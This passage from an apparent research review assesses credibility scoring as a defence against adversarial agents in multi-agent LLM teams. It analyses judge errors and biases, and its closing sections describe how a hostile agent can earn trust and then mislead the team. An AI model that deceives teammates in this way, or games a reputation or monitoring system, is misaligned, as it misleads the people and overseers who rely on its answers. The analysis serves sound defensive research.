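| 20 | 0.581 | 0.452 | 1.161 | 1.357 |
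| 33 | 0.640 | 0.424 | 1.280 | 1.271 |

The honest pair takes the lead after 33 failed rounds. To lead, an honest agent's score must be more than 1.5 times an adversary's. The ratio between the two scores grows by a factor of 1.0075/0.995 each round, so this takes ln(1.5)/ln(1.0075/0.995) = 32.5 rounds, rounded up. Under the published rule, every score falls, but the honest pair still takes the lead after 32 rounds.

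More accurate blame would speed this up, but even if the judge gave the honest agents a contribution of 0 and each adversary 1/3, the honest pair would still need 13 failed rounds. A higher learning rate would also help, but each of the judge's mistakes would then distort the scores more.

Successful rounds with the same contributions have the opposite effect. A reward of 1 multiplies each honest score by 0.9925 and each adversarial score by 1.005. One such success after the 33 failures would again give the adversaries the higher combined score, 1.278 against 1.270 for the honest agents. After 33 successes instead of 33 failures, each adversary would have a score of about 0.59 and each honest agent about 0.39.

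Over many rounds, an agent's score grows by an average of roughly

$$\eta \times \text{average of }\left[r\left(\text{CSc} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\right]$$

per round, as a proportion of its current value. If contributions stay the same whether the team succeeds or fails, the result depends on the average reward. Suppose the team succeeds 70% of the time, with rewards of 1 and -1, so the average reward is 0.4. Adversaries with contributions of 0.25 would gain about 0.2% per round and honest agents with 0.125 would lose about 0.3%. The team would gradually learn to trust its adversaries because it usually succeeded in spite of them.

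To prevent this, the judge has to give the adversaries smaller shares when the team succeeds. If each honest agent received 0.275 and each adversary 0.15 in successful rounds, a success would change the scores exactly as a failure does in the example, and the honest agents' scores would rise relative to the adversaries' in every round. This pattern is reasonable to expect, since honest agents should have more influence on correct answers and adversaries more on wrong ones. But a judge that gave the longest messages the most credit in every round would not produce it.

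### Influence or accuracy

A simpler system would grade each agent's own answer. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does something similar with a reputation score, which is a moving average of an agent's performance on its own tasks. For example, the new score could be 90% of the old score plus 10% of the latest grade. If the two honest agents were always right (grade 1) and the three adversaries always wrong (grade 0), the honest pair would outweigh the adversaries after three rounds. The chosen percentages affect how quickly this happens, but the honest agents' scores would rise and the adversaries' would fall whether or not the team succeeded.

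The two approaches can move the same agent's score in opposite directions. In the other worked example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the correct answer was D and the team answered C. Agent 4 switched between several answers, including C, and finished on D. The judge gave it a contribution of 0.25, and its score fell from 0.4711 to 0.4688. Agent 1 never chose D, but the judge gave it a contribution of only 0.15, and its score rose from 0.4593 to 0.4617. Grading their final answers would have rewarded agent 4 and penalised agent 1. Agent 4's penalty may still be fair, because the agent could have led others to C before switching to D.

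The main advantage of scoring influence is that it can catch an adversary that persuades the team of a wrong answer and then switches to the correct one, which would earn it full marks for its final answer. Grading the answers that agents give before the discussion doesn't solve this, since an adversary can start with the correct answer and argue for a wrong one later. Scoring influence also works for teams in which some agents plan or check the work and have no answer to grade.

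The disadvantage is that influence is hard to observe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MiniRep* that a debate's only visible outcome is the team answer, which doesn't show how much each agent contributed. Their system therefore evaluates each agent's proposal before combining them. Checking a proposal against a reference answer is usually easier than working out from a message log who persuaded whom. Where Ebrahimi and colleagues' judge has a reference answer, it could grade all five agents' answers as well as the team's with a few more calls.

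## Did credibility scoring protect the teams it was tested on?

Credibility scoring protected the teams only partly. In teams of five with three adversaries, showing the coordinator the agents' credibility scores raised accuracy in 22 of 23 comparisons, usually by 5 to 20 percentage points. But a plain majority vote, which uses no scores, did better on one of the two benchmarks where Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted both methods. Teams with credibility scoring also seem to have performed well below a single copy of the same model working alone. Because only credibility scoring received feedback after each question, it is unclear from these tests how much of the gain came from the scoring method itself.

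### The teams and the tests

The five agents and the coordinator in each team ran on the same small model, either Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B (3B and 7B mean 3 billion and 7 billion parameters). GPT-4o mini was the judge.

Two agents were told to solve the problem, and the other three had a hidden instruction to "produce a wrong answer while making it seem plausible". The sample prompt that Ebrahimi and colleagues published does not mention other adversaries, so each adversary works alone.

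The tests covered three communication structures: six random links, a chain in order of credibility, and no communication. When there is no communication, the centroid method picks the team's answer.

Four benchmarks supply the main results:

- GSM8K has mathematical word problems with numerical answers.
- MATH has harder, competition-level problems.
- MMLU-MS has high school mathematics and statistics questions with four options each.
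- ResearchQA has open-ended questions from real web searches.

A fifth benchmark, HumanEval, tests programming, but GPT-4o mini often misjudged the code.

The tests compared credibility scoring with four alternatives. The first was a majority vote on the agents' final answers. "Naive coordination" uses the same coordinator without the scores. The similarity ensemble picks the answer most similar to all the others. The single-agent baseline takes the final answer of one honest agent chosen at random, which requires knowing which agents are honest.

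These models are far behind those of late 2026. Llama 3.2 3B came out in September 2024, and LLMBase's *Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B* page lists a score of 5.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose small models partly because larger ones, such as GPT-4, are harder to mislead. Their results are therefore weak evidence about teams of current models, in which honest agents may resist persuasion better and adversaries may argue better.

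### Gains over a coordinator without scores

The table shows accuracy in percent, first with naive coordination and then with credibility scores. The first number in each cell is the published score minus the published gain.

| Model and structure | GSM8K | MMLU-MS | MATH | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random links | 39.5 → 47.5 | 20.5 → 35.5 | 33.0 → 40.0 | 1.0 → 52.0 |
| Llama, chain | 23.0 → 43.0 | 28.0 → 44.0 | 17.0 → 32.0 | 64.0 → 84.0 |
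| Mistral, random links | 6.0 → 12.0 | 12.0 → 21.0 | 6.0 → 11.5 | 72.0 → 86.0 |
| Mistral, chain | 2.0 → 13.0 | 26.0 → 32.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 | 84.0 → 77.0 |
| Qwen, random links | 65.0 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 43.0 | 65.0 (no gain listed) | 42.0 → 59.0 |
| Qwen, chain | 50.0 → 60.0 | 42.0 → 52.0 | 50.8 → 59.8 | 85.0 → 90.0 |

Credibility scoring raised accuracy by a median of 10 points. Ebrahimi and colleagues write that it raises accuracy by 6 to 30 points for every model on all four benchmarks, but their table shows a 7-point loss for the Mistral chain on ResearchQA and gains of 5 to 51 points in the other cases.

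Most of these changes are too small to trust individually. If a team's true accuracy is $p$ and it answers $n$ questions, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Most of the plots use 100 questions. At an accuracy near 31%, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The difference between two independent scores of that kind has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a gain would need to reach roughly 13 points to stand out from chance. Nine of the 23 changes are that large. Mistral's loss of 7 points could also be due to chance.

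This calculation is only a guide, because a score such as 47.5% can't come from one run of 100 right-or-wrong questions. Some results must involve more questions, repeated runs or partial credit. A paired comparison would also be more precise if both methods answered the same questions, but the paper doesn't include one. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single gain, because 22 gains out of 23 would be very unlikely if the scores had no effect, even allowing for some overlap between the tests.

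The largest gain is also the hardest to interpret. On ResearchQA, accuracy for the Llama team with random links rose from 1% to 52% with credibility scoring, but the same model in a chain reached 64% without it. When the agents worked separately with equal weights, the judge gave no answer full marks but gave 87% at least half marks, so accuracy on these questions depends heavily on where the pass mark is set. GPT-4o mini supplied both the rewards used to train the credibility scores and the grades used to measure success. There was no reference answer to check against, so the team may have learned to favour agents whose style this judge rates highly.

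The chain results combine the effects of credibility scoring and of ordering agents by credibility. In a separate test on a chain with one honest agent and four adversaries, the credibility method again outperformed the other methods over 50 rounds, but it used a chain ordered by credibility while the others used an unordered one. If the main table follows the same design, part of the chain's gain comes from placing trusted agents first. The order is also fixed at the start of the experiment, when all scores should still be equal, so it presumably relied on scores from an earlier run, which the other methods did not have.

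The main results don't include a run without adversaries, so they don't show how much of the damage the defence undid. Published scores for the models working alone give a rough baseline. NVIDIA's copy of the Llama 3.2 model card lists 77.7% for the 3B version on GSM8K, with eight worked examples in the prompt. With random links, naive coordination fell 38 points short of that, and credibility scoring recovered 8 of those points. In the chain, naive coordination fell 55 points short, and credibility scoring recovered 20. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 75.5% on MATH for Qwen2.5 7B alone, while the best defended team scored 65.0%. These gaps are approximate because the prompts differed, but at least for Llama the gap is too large to dismiss.

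### Agents that never communicate

The gains were smaller without communication. The table compares Llama teams that worked separately with the Llama team that used random links and credibility scores.

| Benchmark | Separate, equal weights | Separate, credibility weights | Random links, credibility scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.0% | 57.6% | 47.5% |
| MATH | 27.0% | 32.75% | 40.0% |
| MMLU-MS | 35.0% | 37.0% | 35.5% |

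The average gain for separate agents was 3.8 points on these three benchmarks, compared with 10 points for the same model with random links. Adversaries can't persuade the other agents when they can't talk to them, so there are fewer errors for the scoring to correct. The aggregation method may also matter. Under the centroid method, two honest agents need much higher weights to beat three adversaries that agree, whereas a coordinator can follow the agent with the highest score, however small its lead.

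On the two mathematics benchmarks, most of the gain came from answers that moved from partial to full marks. The share of partly correct answers fell by 1.6 points on GSM8K and by 5.7 on MATH, where the share of fully correct answers rose by slightly more. On MATH, the weights seem to have helped the team choose a better version of a partly correct answer more often than they helped it avoid a completely wrong one.

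On GSM8K, a team whose agents worked separately and were trusted equally scored 54.0%, while a team whose agents talked to each other before the credibility defence was applied scored 47.5%. On MATH, the team with the defence scored higher. The two setups also used different aggregators, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of conversation, but it shows that a team with a credibility defence can do worse than a simpler team without one.

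### The level of guessing

Random guessing on MMLU-MS would be right 25% of the time. With random links, naive coordination scored below that for all three models, so at least part of each gain from credibility scoring on this benchmark only made up the shortfall. Qwen gained 25.5 points, of which 7.5 brought it up to the level of guessing and 18 took it above. Mistral's defended team scored 21.0%, still below the level of guessing.

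The same problem affects the main evidence on the number of adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five with one to four adversaries on MMLU-MS. Credibility scoring stayed within 2 points of 31%, while the other methods never exceeded 24%. They present this as a sign that the method is insensitive to the number of adversaries.

A score of 31% on 100 questions is only 1.3 standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing. Four such scores are stronger evidence. If each came from a different set of 100 questions, their average would have a standard error of 2.3 points and be about 2.6 standard errors above guessing. If the four tests reused the same questions, the evidence is weaker. Credibility scoring probably beat guessing here, but not by much, and its rivals did no better than a method that ignored the agents.

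The flat line is also odd, because a team with four honest agents should do better than a team with one, unless the honest agents are close to guessing or a single adversary does as much harm as four. A good defence would keep accuracy high when adversaries join, but in this test accuracy was already low with one adversary and stayed low with more. Testing a team with no adversaries would show whether the agents were accurate without them.

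The description of the test doesn't include the model's name. With three adversaries and random links, the main results on the same benchmark are 35.5%, 21.0% and 43.0%, all outside the range of 29% to 33%. Llama's 35.5% is close enough that chance could explain the difference.

A related test, also on MMLU-MS, varied the number of links from zero to ten. Accuracy with credibility scoring levelled off at six links and fell beyond seven, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to information overload. The other methods lost accuracy sharply as communication increased, and credibility scoring led them by about 10 points. These results fit the idea that discussion gives adversaries more chances to persuade, and that the scores limit the effect.

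The best number of links is less certain, since one more link is unlikely to change accuracy by more than the sampling error. The test also doesn't reach a fully connected team, because links can repeat and ten draws cover only about 6.5 of the ten possible pairs on average. The main result on MMLU-MS may be slightly inflated, because the main experiments use six links, the number that worked best on that benchmark.

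### A hostile majority that didn't act together

The central claim is that credibility scoring works even when most of the team is hostile. Majority voting came second on MMLU-MS and first on GSM8K, where it beat credibility scoring with all three models, even though an equal vote should fail against a united majority. The published gains are measured against naive coordination, so they understate how well majority voting did.

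Ebrahimi and colleagues offer two explanations. For MMLU-MS, they note that adversaries sometimes ended on the correct answer, either because honest agents had persuaded them or because they were hiding their role after misleading others. For GSM8K, they blame the contribution scores. Tracing who influenced whom is harder in a long calculation, so the judge makes more mistakes and sometimes gives weight to the wrong agents. Majority voting avoids this problem because it doesn't use contribution scores.

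One worked example suggests that some adversaries were barely hostile to begin with. The correct answer was B, and three of the five agents opened with B, including two that the example treats as adversaries. A majority vote before the discussion would have given the right answer. After six exchanges, no agent answered B, and the team answered C.

A small model may be bad at giving wrong answers on purpose, because it has to identify the correct answer to avoid it reliably. Suppose a model can solve 40% of four-option questions. If it rejects the option it would normally choose and picks one of the other three at random, it will still be right on 0.6/3 = 20% of questions.

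Another, simpler reason majority voting did well on GSM8K is that adversaries working alone tend to make different mistakes. Suppose both honest agents are right, and each of the three adversaries picks one of the three wrong options on an MMLU-MS question at random. There are 27 possible combinations. In six of them (22%), the adversaries all choose different options and the correct answer wins. In 18 (67%), two adversaries match and the vote is tied. All three adversaries match and win in only three (11%).

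On GSM8K, the answer can be any number, so independent mistakes rarely match. Two honest agents that agree will usually win, even though they are outnumbered. If each is right 77.7% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 60% of questions. That is a little above the 54.0% that equal weights achieved when the Llama agents worked separately.

A stricter test would use adversaries that cooperate. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, told theirs to argue for the most defensible wrong answer and to give way to their allies. They also checked the adversaries' proposals and found that 87% to 100% were wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues give no such figure, but they acknowledge that their adversaries became easier to influence as the discussion went on and that real ones might be harder to detect. Their results therefore support resistance to several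 agents that make separate mistakes, a weaker claim than resistance to a majority that acts together.

### Feedback or the scoring rule?

Credibility scoring updated its scores after every question using the judge's grade, and the judge usually had a reference answer to help it grade. The four methods it was compared with used no feedback from earlier questions. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of knowing how earlier answers turned out from the benefit of using contributions and rewards to turn that knowledge into credibility scores.

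A simple control would separate the effect of measuring influence from the effect of the feedback. The agents, conversations, coordinator and judge would stay the same, but the judge would grade each agent's own answer instead of estimating the agent's influence. The coordinator would see each agent's average grade so far in place of its credibility score. If credibility scoring still did better, measuring influence would explain the advantage. If it did no better, the feedback would explain the gain, and measuring influence would add nothing.

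The control would need only a few more calls to the judge. On GSM8K and MMLU-MS, a program could replace most of those calls by comparing each final number or letter with the answer key. A second control could give the coordinator the real credibility scores, shuffled among the agents. If accuracy hardly changed, the coordinator would not be using the scores to tell the agents apart.

Stan and Napoletano ran a comparison that was fairer in this respect, though it didn't include credibility scoring. A team of three models (Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano) judged whether claims were true, and every method that learned from feedback received the same roughly 25 labelled questions.

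| Method | Uses labels | No adversaries | One of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Reliability estimated from agreement | No | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% |
| Gated vote | Yes | 72.6% | 75.1% | 66.1% |
| Stacking | Yes | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |
| Their best model | Yes | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |

The gated vote uses feedback only to ignore any agent that did no better than chance on the labelled questions. Stacking is a regression that learns how much weight to give each agent's support or opposition. With two of the three agents adversarial, the gated vote scored 29 points higher than the majority vote, and the best model scored another 23 points higher. Feedback and a very simple rule were therefore enough for more than half of the total gain.

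Much of the remaining gain may be impossible for credibility scoring to achieve, because it can't count a hostile agent's vote in reverse. Stacking and the best model can, which is why they did better with two adversaries than with none. The gated vote is therefore the closer comparison for credibility scoring. The method that estimated reliability from agreement alone did worse than an equal vote, because it rated the two adversaries as reliable when they agreed with each other.

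Zhang and colleagues followed the same principle when they tested MiniRep. Every method that kept a record of past behaviour received the same feedback after each task, including a baseline that kept only one quality score per agent. When no agent was hostile, plain majority voting was the best of the seven baselines on three of four measures. When three of the ten agents were adversaries, a method based on past behaviour was the best baseline on all four. Each dataset had only 100 tasks, so small differences between methods could be chance, but the results suggest that a majority vote is a harder baseline to beat than a coordinator without scores, at least when no agent is hostile.

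A control for credibility scoring should also grade the answers agents give before the discussion. When two of the three agents were adversaries, a simpler version of Stan and Napoletano's proposed model was right 73.6% of the time using the whole discussion and 93.3% using only the first answers. The honest agents often changed their minds under pressure from the adversaries, and no weighting of their final answers could fully make up for that.

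## What happens when the judge that assigns credibility is wrong?

A bad judge can make credibility scoring worse than using no scores. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a much weaker judge, the accuracy of their best mathematics team fell from 75.5% to either about 35% or 21.5%, depending on how one reads the published figure. The same agents reached 65.0% with a coordinator that saw no credibility scores.

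### Two verdicts, two kinds of error

The judge supplies both the reward for the team answer and the agents' contribution scores. An error in the reward reverses the change in every agent's credibility score, while an error in the contribution scores moves credit or blame from one agent to another.

Suppose agents A and B are honest, agents C, D and E are adversaries, and all five have a score of 0.5. C persuades the team to give a wrong answer. The judge should assign a reward of -1 and contributions of 0.1 each to A and B, 0.4 to C, and 0.2 each to D and E. The table shows the scores after one update, using the centred rule and a learning rate of 0.1. In the third column, the judge rewards the wrong answer as if it were right. In the fourth, it swaps the contributions of A and C.

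| Agent | Both verdicts right | Wrong reward | Wrong contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.490 |
| B (honest) | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| C (led the team astray) | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| D and E (adversaries) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The wrong reward raises C's score for misleading the team and lowers both honest agents' scores. The wrong contributions lower A's score for what C did. If the judge made both mistakes at once, A would gain and C would lose, so two errors can partly cancel.

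A single error matters little, because each update here changes a score by at most 2%. Frequent errors slow the learning or reverse it. In the earlier example, two honest agents needed 33 failed rounds to outweigh three adversaries. If the judge rewarded a quarter of the wrong answers, the honest agents would need about 65 rounds. If it rewarded half, they would make no progress, and if it rewarded more than half, the adversaries would gain.

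The update rule has no term for the judge's error rate, which is a common omission. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation systems either treat a judge's verdicts as ground truth or correct them by rule of thumb.

### Tests with an unreliable judge

The weaker judge was Llama 3.2 3B, which graded a team of Qwen2.5 agents on GSM8K. Ebrahimi and colleagues write that accuracy fell "by 54%", which would leave it at about 35% if they mean a relative fall, or 21.5% if they mean percentage points. They probably mean percentage points, since they use the percent sign that way elsewhere. If Llama also graded the answers used to measure accuracy, some of the drop could be grading error.

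A bad judge can do harm because the coordinator relies on its scores. With three adversaries in a team of five, random scores would rank an adversary highest 60% of the time.

Llama sometimes returned unusable contribution scores, such as [0.2, 0.8] for a team of five. A program that took this list literally would give the second agent 80% of the influence and three agents none. After a failed round, the second agent would lose 6% of its credibility score, several times the usual change. Credibility scores fluctuated much more under Llama than under GPT-4o mini. Llama produced both the rewards and the contribution scores, so we can't tell from this test which errors did more damage.

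When GPT-4o mini judged answers on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it often gave faulty code the full reward of 1, even though its prompt included a reference solution and a set of tests. On a sample of 50 questions, the team with credibility scoring solved 16% when its agents were connected in a chain and 12% when they were linked at random. A single honest agent had solved 32% before any discussion.

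The judge's errors can't explain most of the poor result, although Ebrahimi and colleagues blame them for it. The single agent's accuracy also fell to 16% after the discussion, and its answer doesn't depend on credibility scores. The discussion with adversaries therefore probably caused the loss, and the judge's errors may explain why credibility scoring recovered none of it. The gap between 16% and 12% is only two questions.

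False passes do the most damage when a team is usually wrong. If a team solves 7 of 50 problems and the judge passes a fifth of the other 43 answers, it rewards about nine wrong answers and at most seven right ones.

### Can a judge tell who influenced the answer?

One of the two worked examples from Ebrahimi and colleagues contains a doubtful contribution score. The correct answer was B and the team answered C. Agent 5, an adversary, answered C at every step, but the judge gave it only an equal share of the influence, 0.20. Its credibility score stayed at 0.5139, the highest in the team. Agent 3, another adversary, never answered C but received a contribution score of 0.40. The full conversation might justify this, since agent 3 could have talked the others out of B.

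Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that the judge's estimates lead to much the same credibility scores as Shapley values do. Their evidence is that the scores follow similar patterns over time, and they give no measure of agreement.

A direct comparison with exact Shapley values is less encouraging. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated how much each of three agents contributed to answers on 50 medical cases. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.479 with the exact values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If there were no ties, the judge would have ordered about 74% of pairs of agents correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The agents worked separately, so the judge didn't even have to trace who had persuaded whom.

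A more structured method raised the correlation to 0.814 with the same number of calls. The model traced which statements in the final answer depended on which agents' statements, and a formula turned those links into shares. The Shapley values came from the same model's grading, which was slightly unstable. In three repeated runs at temperature 0, its grades for the full team's answer differed on 5% of the criteria.

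More evidence comes from a related task, in which a judge reads the log of a team that failed its task and names the agent responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 184 such logs. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on part of the same benchmark. The table shows how often each judge named the right agent. The figures for guessing and GPT-4o come from the first study, and the rest from the second.

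| Judge | Shorter logs (average 9 steps) | Longer logs (average 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 82.1% |

Llama 3.2 3B, the judge that ruined the scores on GSM8K, did little better than guessing on the shorter logs, although a different prompt raised its accuracy to 38.1%. Even Claude Opus 5 blamed the wrong agent in a third of the shorter logs. The newer models' percentages are consistent with samples of only 63 shorter and 28 longer logs, so small differences between them mean little. The two groups of logs also come from different systems, but Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that accuracy fell with log length within the longer group.

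*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that LLM judges often confuse the source of an error with its effects. In a debate, such a judge might blame an honest agent that repeated an adversary's false claim. The agents in the paper were not hostile, and identifying the agent that caused a failure is different from deciding how much influence each agent should have, but both tasks require a judge to separate an error's source from its effects.

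Credibility scoring doesn't need the right verdict in every round. In the longer logs, Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their prompting methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), a study of work shared between people and AI, tested the effect of errors more directly by randomly corrupting up to 30% of a judge's labels of who had contributed what. Each of its four findings still held in at least half of 300 simulated datasets. Holding in half the datasets is a lenient standard, and the test didn't cover systematic errors.

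### How known biases could reach the scores

The judge's known biases could affect either verdict. The effects described here are inferences, since nobody appears to have measured them in a credibility system.

The sample prompt for contributions asks for a list in which the first number always belongs to the same agent, so a judge biased towards the first position would favour that agent in every round. With rewards of 1 for success and -1 for failure, an extra 0.05 per round would make the agent's score about 22% too high after 100 rounds if the team succeeds 70% of the time, and about 18% too low if it succeeds 30% of the time.

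**Length.** A judge may treat long messages as large contributions. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a similar problem, in which judges comparing agents' logs prefer the longer one whether or not the extra steps add anything. A long-winded adversary would gain credibility in a team that usually succeeds, while an honest agent that explained its work at length would lose credibility in a team that usually fails. Length could also affect the reward, particularly on open-ended questions, where the judge has no reference answer. If the judge overrated a long wrong answer, the agents behind it would gain credibility.

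**Self-preference.** A judge might give more credit to an agent built on its own model, or a higher reward to a team answer in that agent's style. The main experiments couldn't reveal this, because all the agents in a team used one model and the judge used another. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) hints at such a bias, though it didn't study credibility scoring. Two judges decided whether models had flagged an error in 200 trials, and they disagreed on 15. Seven of those were among the 40 trials in which one judge, Qwen-72B, assessed its own model. Qwen-72B was the more lenient judge in 14 of the 15. Labels could have a similar effect if the log named each agent's model and the judge recognised its own name, or if the log falsely described an agent as a copy of the judge.

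A judge can also treat agents unequally without knowing who they are. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that assessed web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of logs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but an agent that produces long logs would receive less credit for its successes.

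Text that an agent writes specifically for the judge can also sway the verdict.

### Could the judge answer the question itself?

Ebrahimi and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own method. A stronger judge would make fewer errors, but a model good enough to assign credit might answer the question better than the team does. They make the same criticism of an earlier debate system that relied on a stronger model for its final check.

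The experiments can't settle this, because they don't include GPT-4o mini answering the questions alone. That would take one call per question, while the team needs five agents, a coordinator and two calls to the judge. When the judge has a reference solution, the answer is already known, so the team adds nothing on that question. The scores become useful only later, on questions without a known answer.

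The objection is weaker when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Solving x³ - 2x - 21 = 0 takes some work, but anyone can check that x = 3 is a solution, because 27 - 6 - 21 = 0. Similarly, a program can run tests on code that it could not have written. HumanEval came with such tests, so running them would have prevented most of the false rewards, leaving only those for faulty code that the tests missed. The objection is also weaker when the agents have tools or information that the judge lacks.

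Judging an answer is not always easier than solving the problem, as GPT-4's mistake over the book prices showed.

Even when code is easy to check, a test can show that it fails but not which agent persuaded the others to write it that way. *Catching One in Five* (2026) similarly points out that benchmarks that check the final state of a database avoid the judge's blind spots but can't locate where the agent went wrong.

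### Safeguards

Where an executable check exists, it should set the reward, and it can also help measure each agent's contribution. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent's contribution, keeps the other agents fixed, and scores the result with an external verifier. However, *The Trace Is the State* (2026) explains that the measured difference includes both the value of the agent's message and the effect of its absence on what later agents read.

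The system should reject any list of contributions with the wrong number of entries, request it again, and leave the scores unchanged if the second request also fails. Unreadable output can distort results even when a judge's readable verdicts are reasonable. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one judge's estimates of deception moved closer to those of the main judge, GPT-5.1, when the analysis excluded outputs that a program couldn't read.

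Shuffling can turn a steady order bias into random error. The system would give the agents new labels in each round, list their answers in a random order, and match the contributions back to the agents afterwards. If the judge gave the first-listed agent 0.05 too much, each of five agents would receive that bonus in about a fifth of the rounds. The messages have to stay in the order the agents sent them, or the judge couldn't tell who influenced whom.

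Anonymity would guard the judge against bias from labels, though not from style, and it may also help the agents. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that hiding who wrote each response made debates more trustworthy, because it reduced harmful changes of answer more than helpful ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest using several judges, which would help if one judge produced a malformed list but not if the judges shared a bias. Choosing better judges also helps, within limits. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for a very small model to about 0.13 for the strongest ones.

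Random human checks can correct even a shared bias. Ameur and colleagues estimate an agent's success rate with

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi}(Y_i - m_i)\right]$$

Here $m_i$ is the predicted chance that answer $i$ is right, which can come from the judge's verdict. $R_i$ is 1 if a person checks the answer and 0 otherwise, $\varphi$ is the chance of a check, and $Y_i$ is the person's verdict. Suppose the judge passes 70 of an agent's 100 answers. A person checks 10 at random and finds two that the judge wrongly passed. Each checked answer represents ten, so these two errors lower the estimated number of right answers from 70 to 50.

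Ameur and colleagues compared this with the usual correction, which applies one pair of error rates to every agent. In a simulation with four agents, the usual correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random checks kept the average error of each estimate below 0.3 percentage points. The method measures how often an agent is right, so using it in a team would mean checking the agents' own answers. This is simpler than judging their influence.

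## What if an adversary earns a good reputation first?

An adversary that behaves well until the team trusts it can do more damage than in a team that keeps no scores. In a test by Abedini and colleagues, a hostile agent first answered ten warm-up questions correctly. It then made 46% to 95% of the honest agents give up a correct answer, depending on the model, compared with 9% to 49% when the team used no trust weights. Discounting old behaviour, cutting trust faster than it grows and checking every new answer reduce the damage, but each also disadvantages honest agents.

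Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test this attack on credibility scoring, because they told their adversaries to give wrong answers from the start. Their update rule seems vulnerable to it. Suppose an agent in a team of five earns a contribution score of 0.4 in each of 30 successful rounds. Under the centred rule with a learning rate of 0.1, its credibility score rises from 0.5 to 0.91, while the other four fall to about 0.43. If it then leads the team to ten wrong answers, with the same contribution score each time, its credibility drops only to 0.74 and the others recover to 0.45. It would take about 30 wrong answers to bring its credibility back to 0.5.

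### How a good record protects an attacker

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for online commerce that researchers still use as a baseline. If an agent has had $g$ good outcomes and $b$ bad ones, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{g + 1}{g + b + 2}$$

The score estimates the chance that an agent's next outcome will be good. It is the number of good rounds plus 1, divided by the total number of rounds plus 2, so a new agent scores 1/2 and a single result can't push the score to 0 or 1. After 90 good rounds, the score is 91/92, or 0.99. Ten bad rounds then lower it only to 91/102, or 0.89. The agent would have to fail 91 times in a row, counting those ten, to score below one half.

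ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the Beta model assumes each party has a fixed probability of success. This assumption is reasonable for an unreliable machine, but not for an adversary, who can choose when to fail.

The usual remedy is a forgetting factor. Before each new outcome, the system multiplies both counts by a number below 1, such as 0.9. Older outcomes then count for less, and with a factor of 0.9 the two counts together can never exceed the equivalent of 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10 rounds.

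| Point in the sequence | Score without forgetting | Score with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| After 90 good rounds | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| After 1 bad round | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| After 10 bad rounds | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| After 10 more good rounds | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Forgetting catches the attacker much sooner, but it also penalises ordinary mistakes more heavily. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, an honest agent that is right 80% of the time would have an average score of 0.75. Such an agent will occasionally make three mistakes in a row, which would lower its score from 0.75 to 0.57. Without forgetting, the same three mistakes after 100 rounds would lower its score by about 0.02.

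Forgetting old behaviour also lets an attacker regain its credibility. The attacker in the table is back at 0.73 after ten good rounds, almost level with the honest agent. It could alternate between attacking and behaving well indefinitely.

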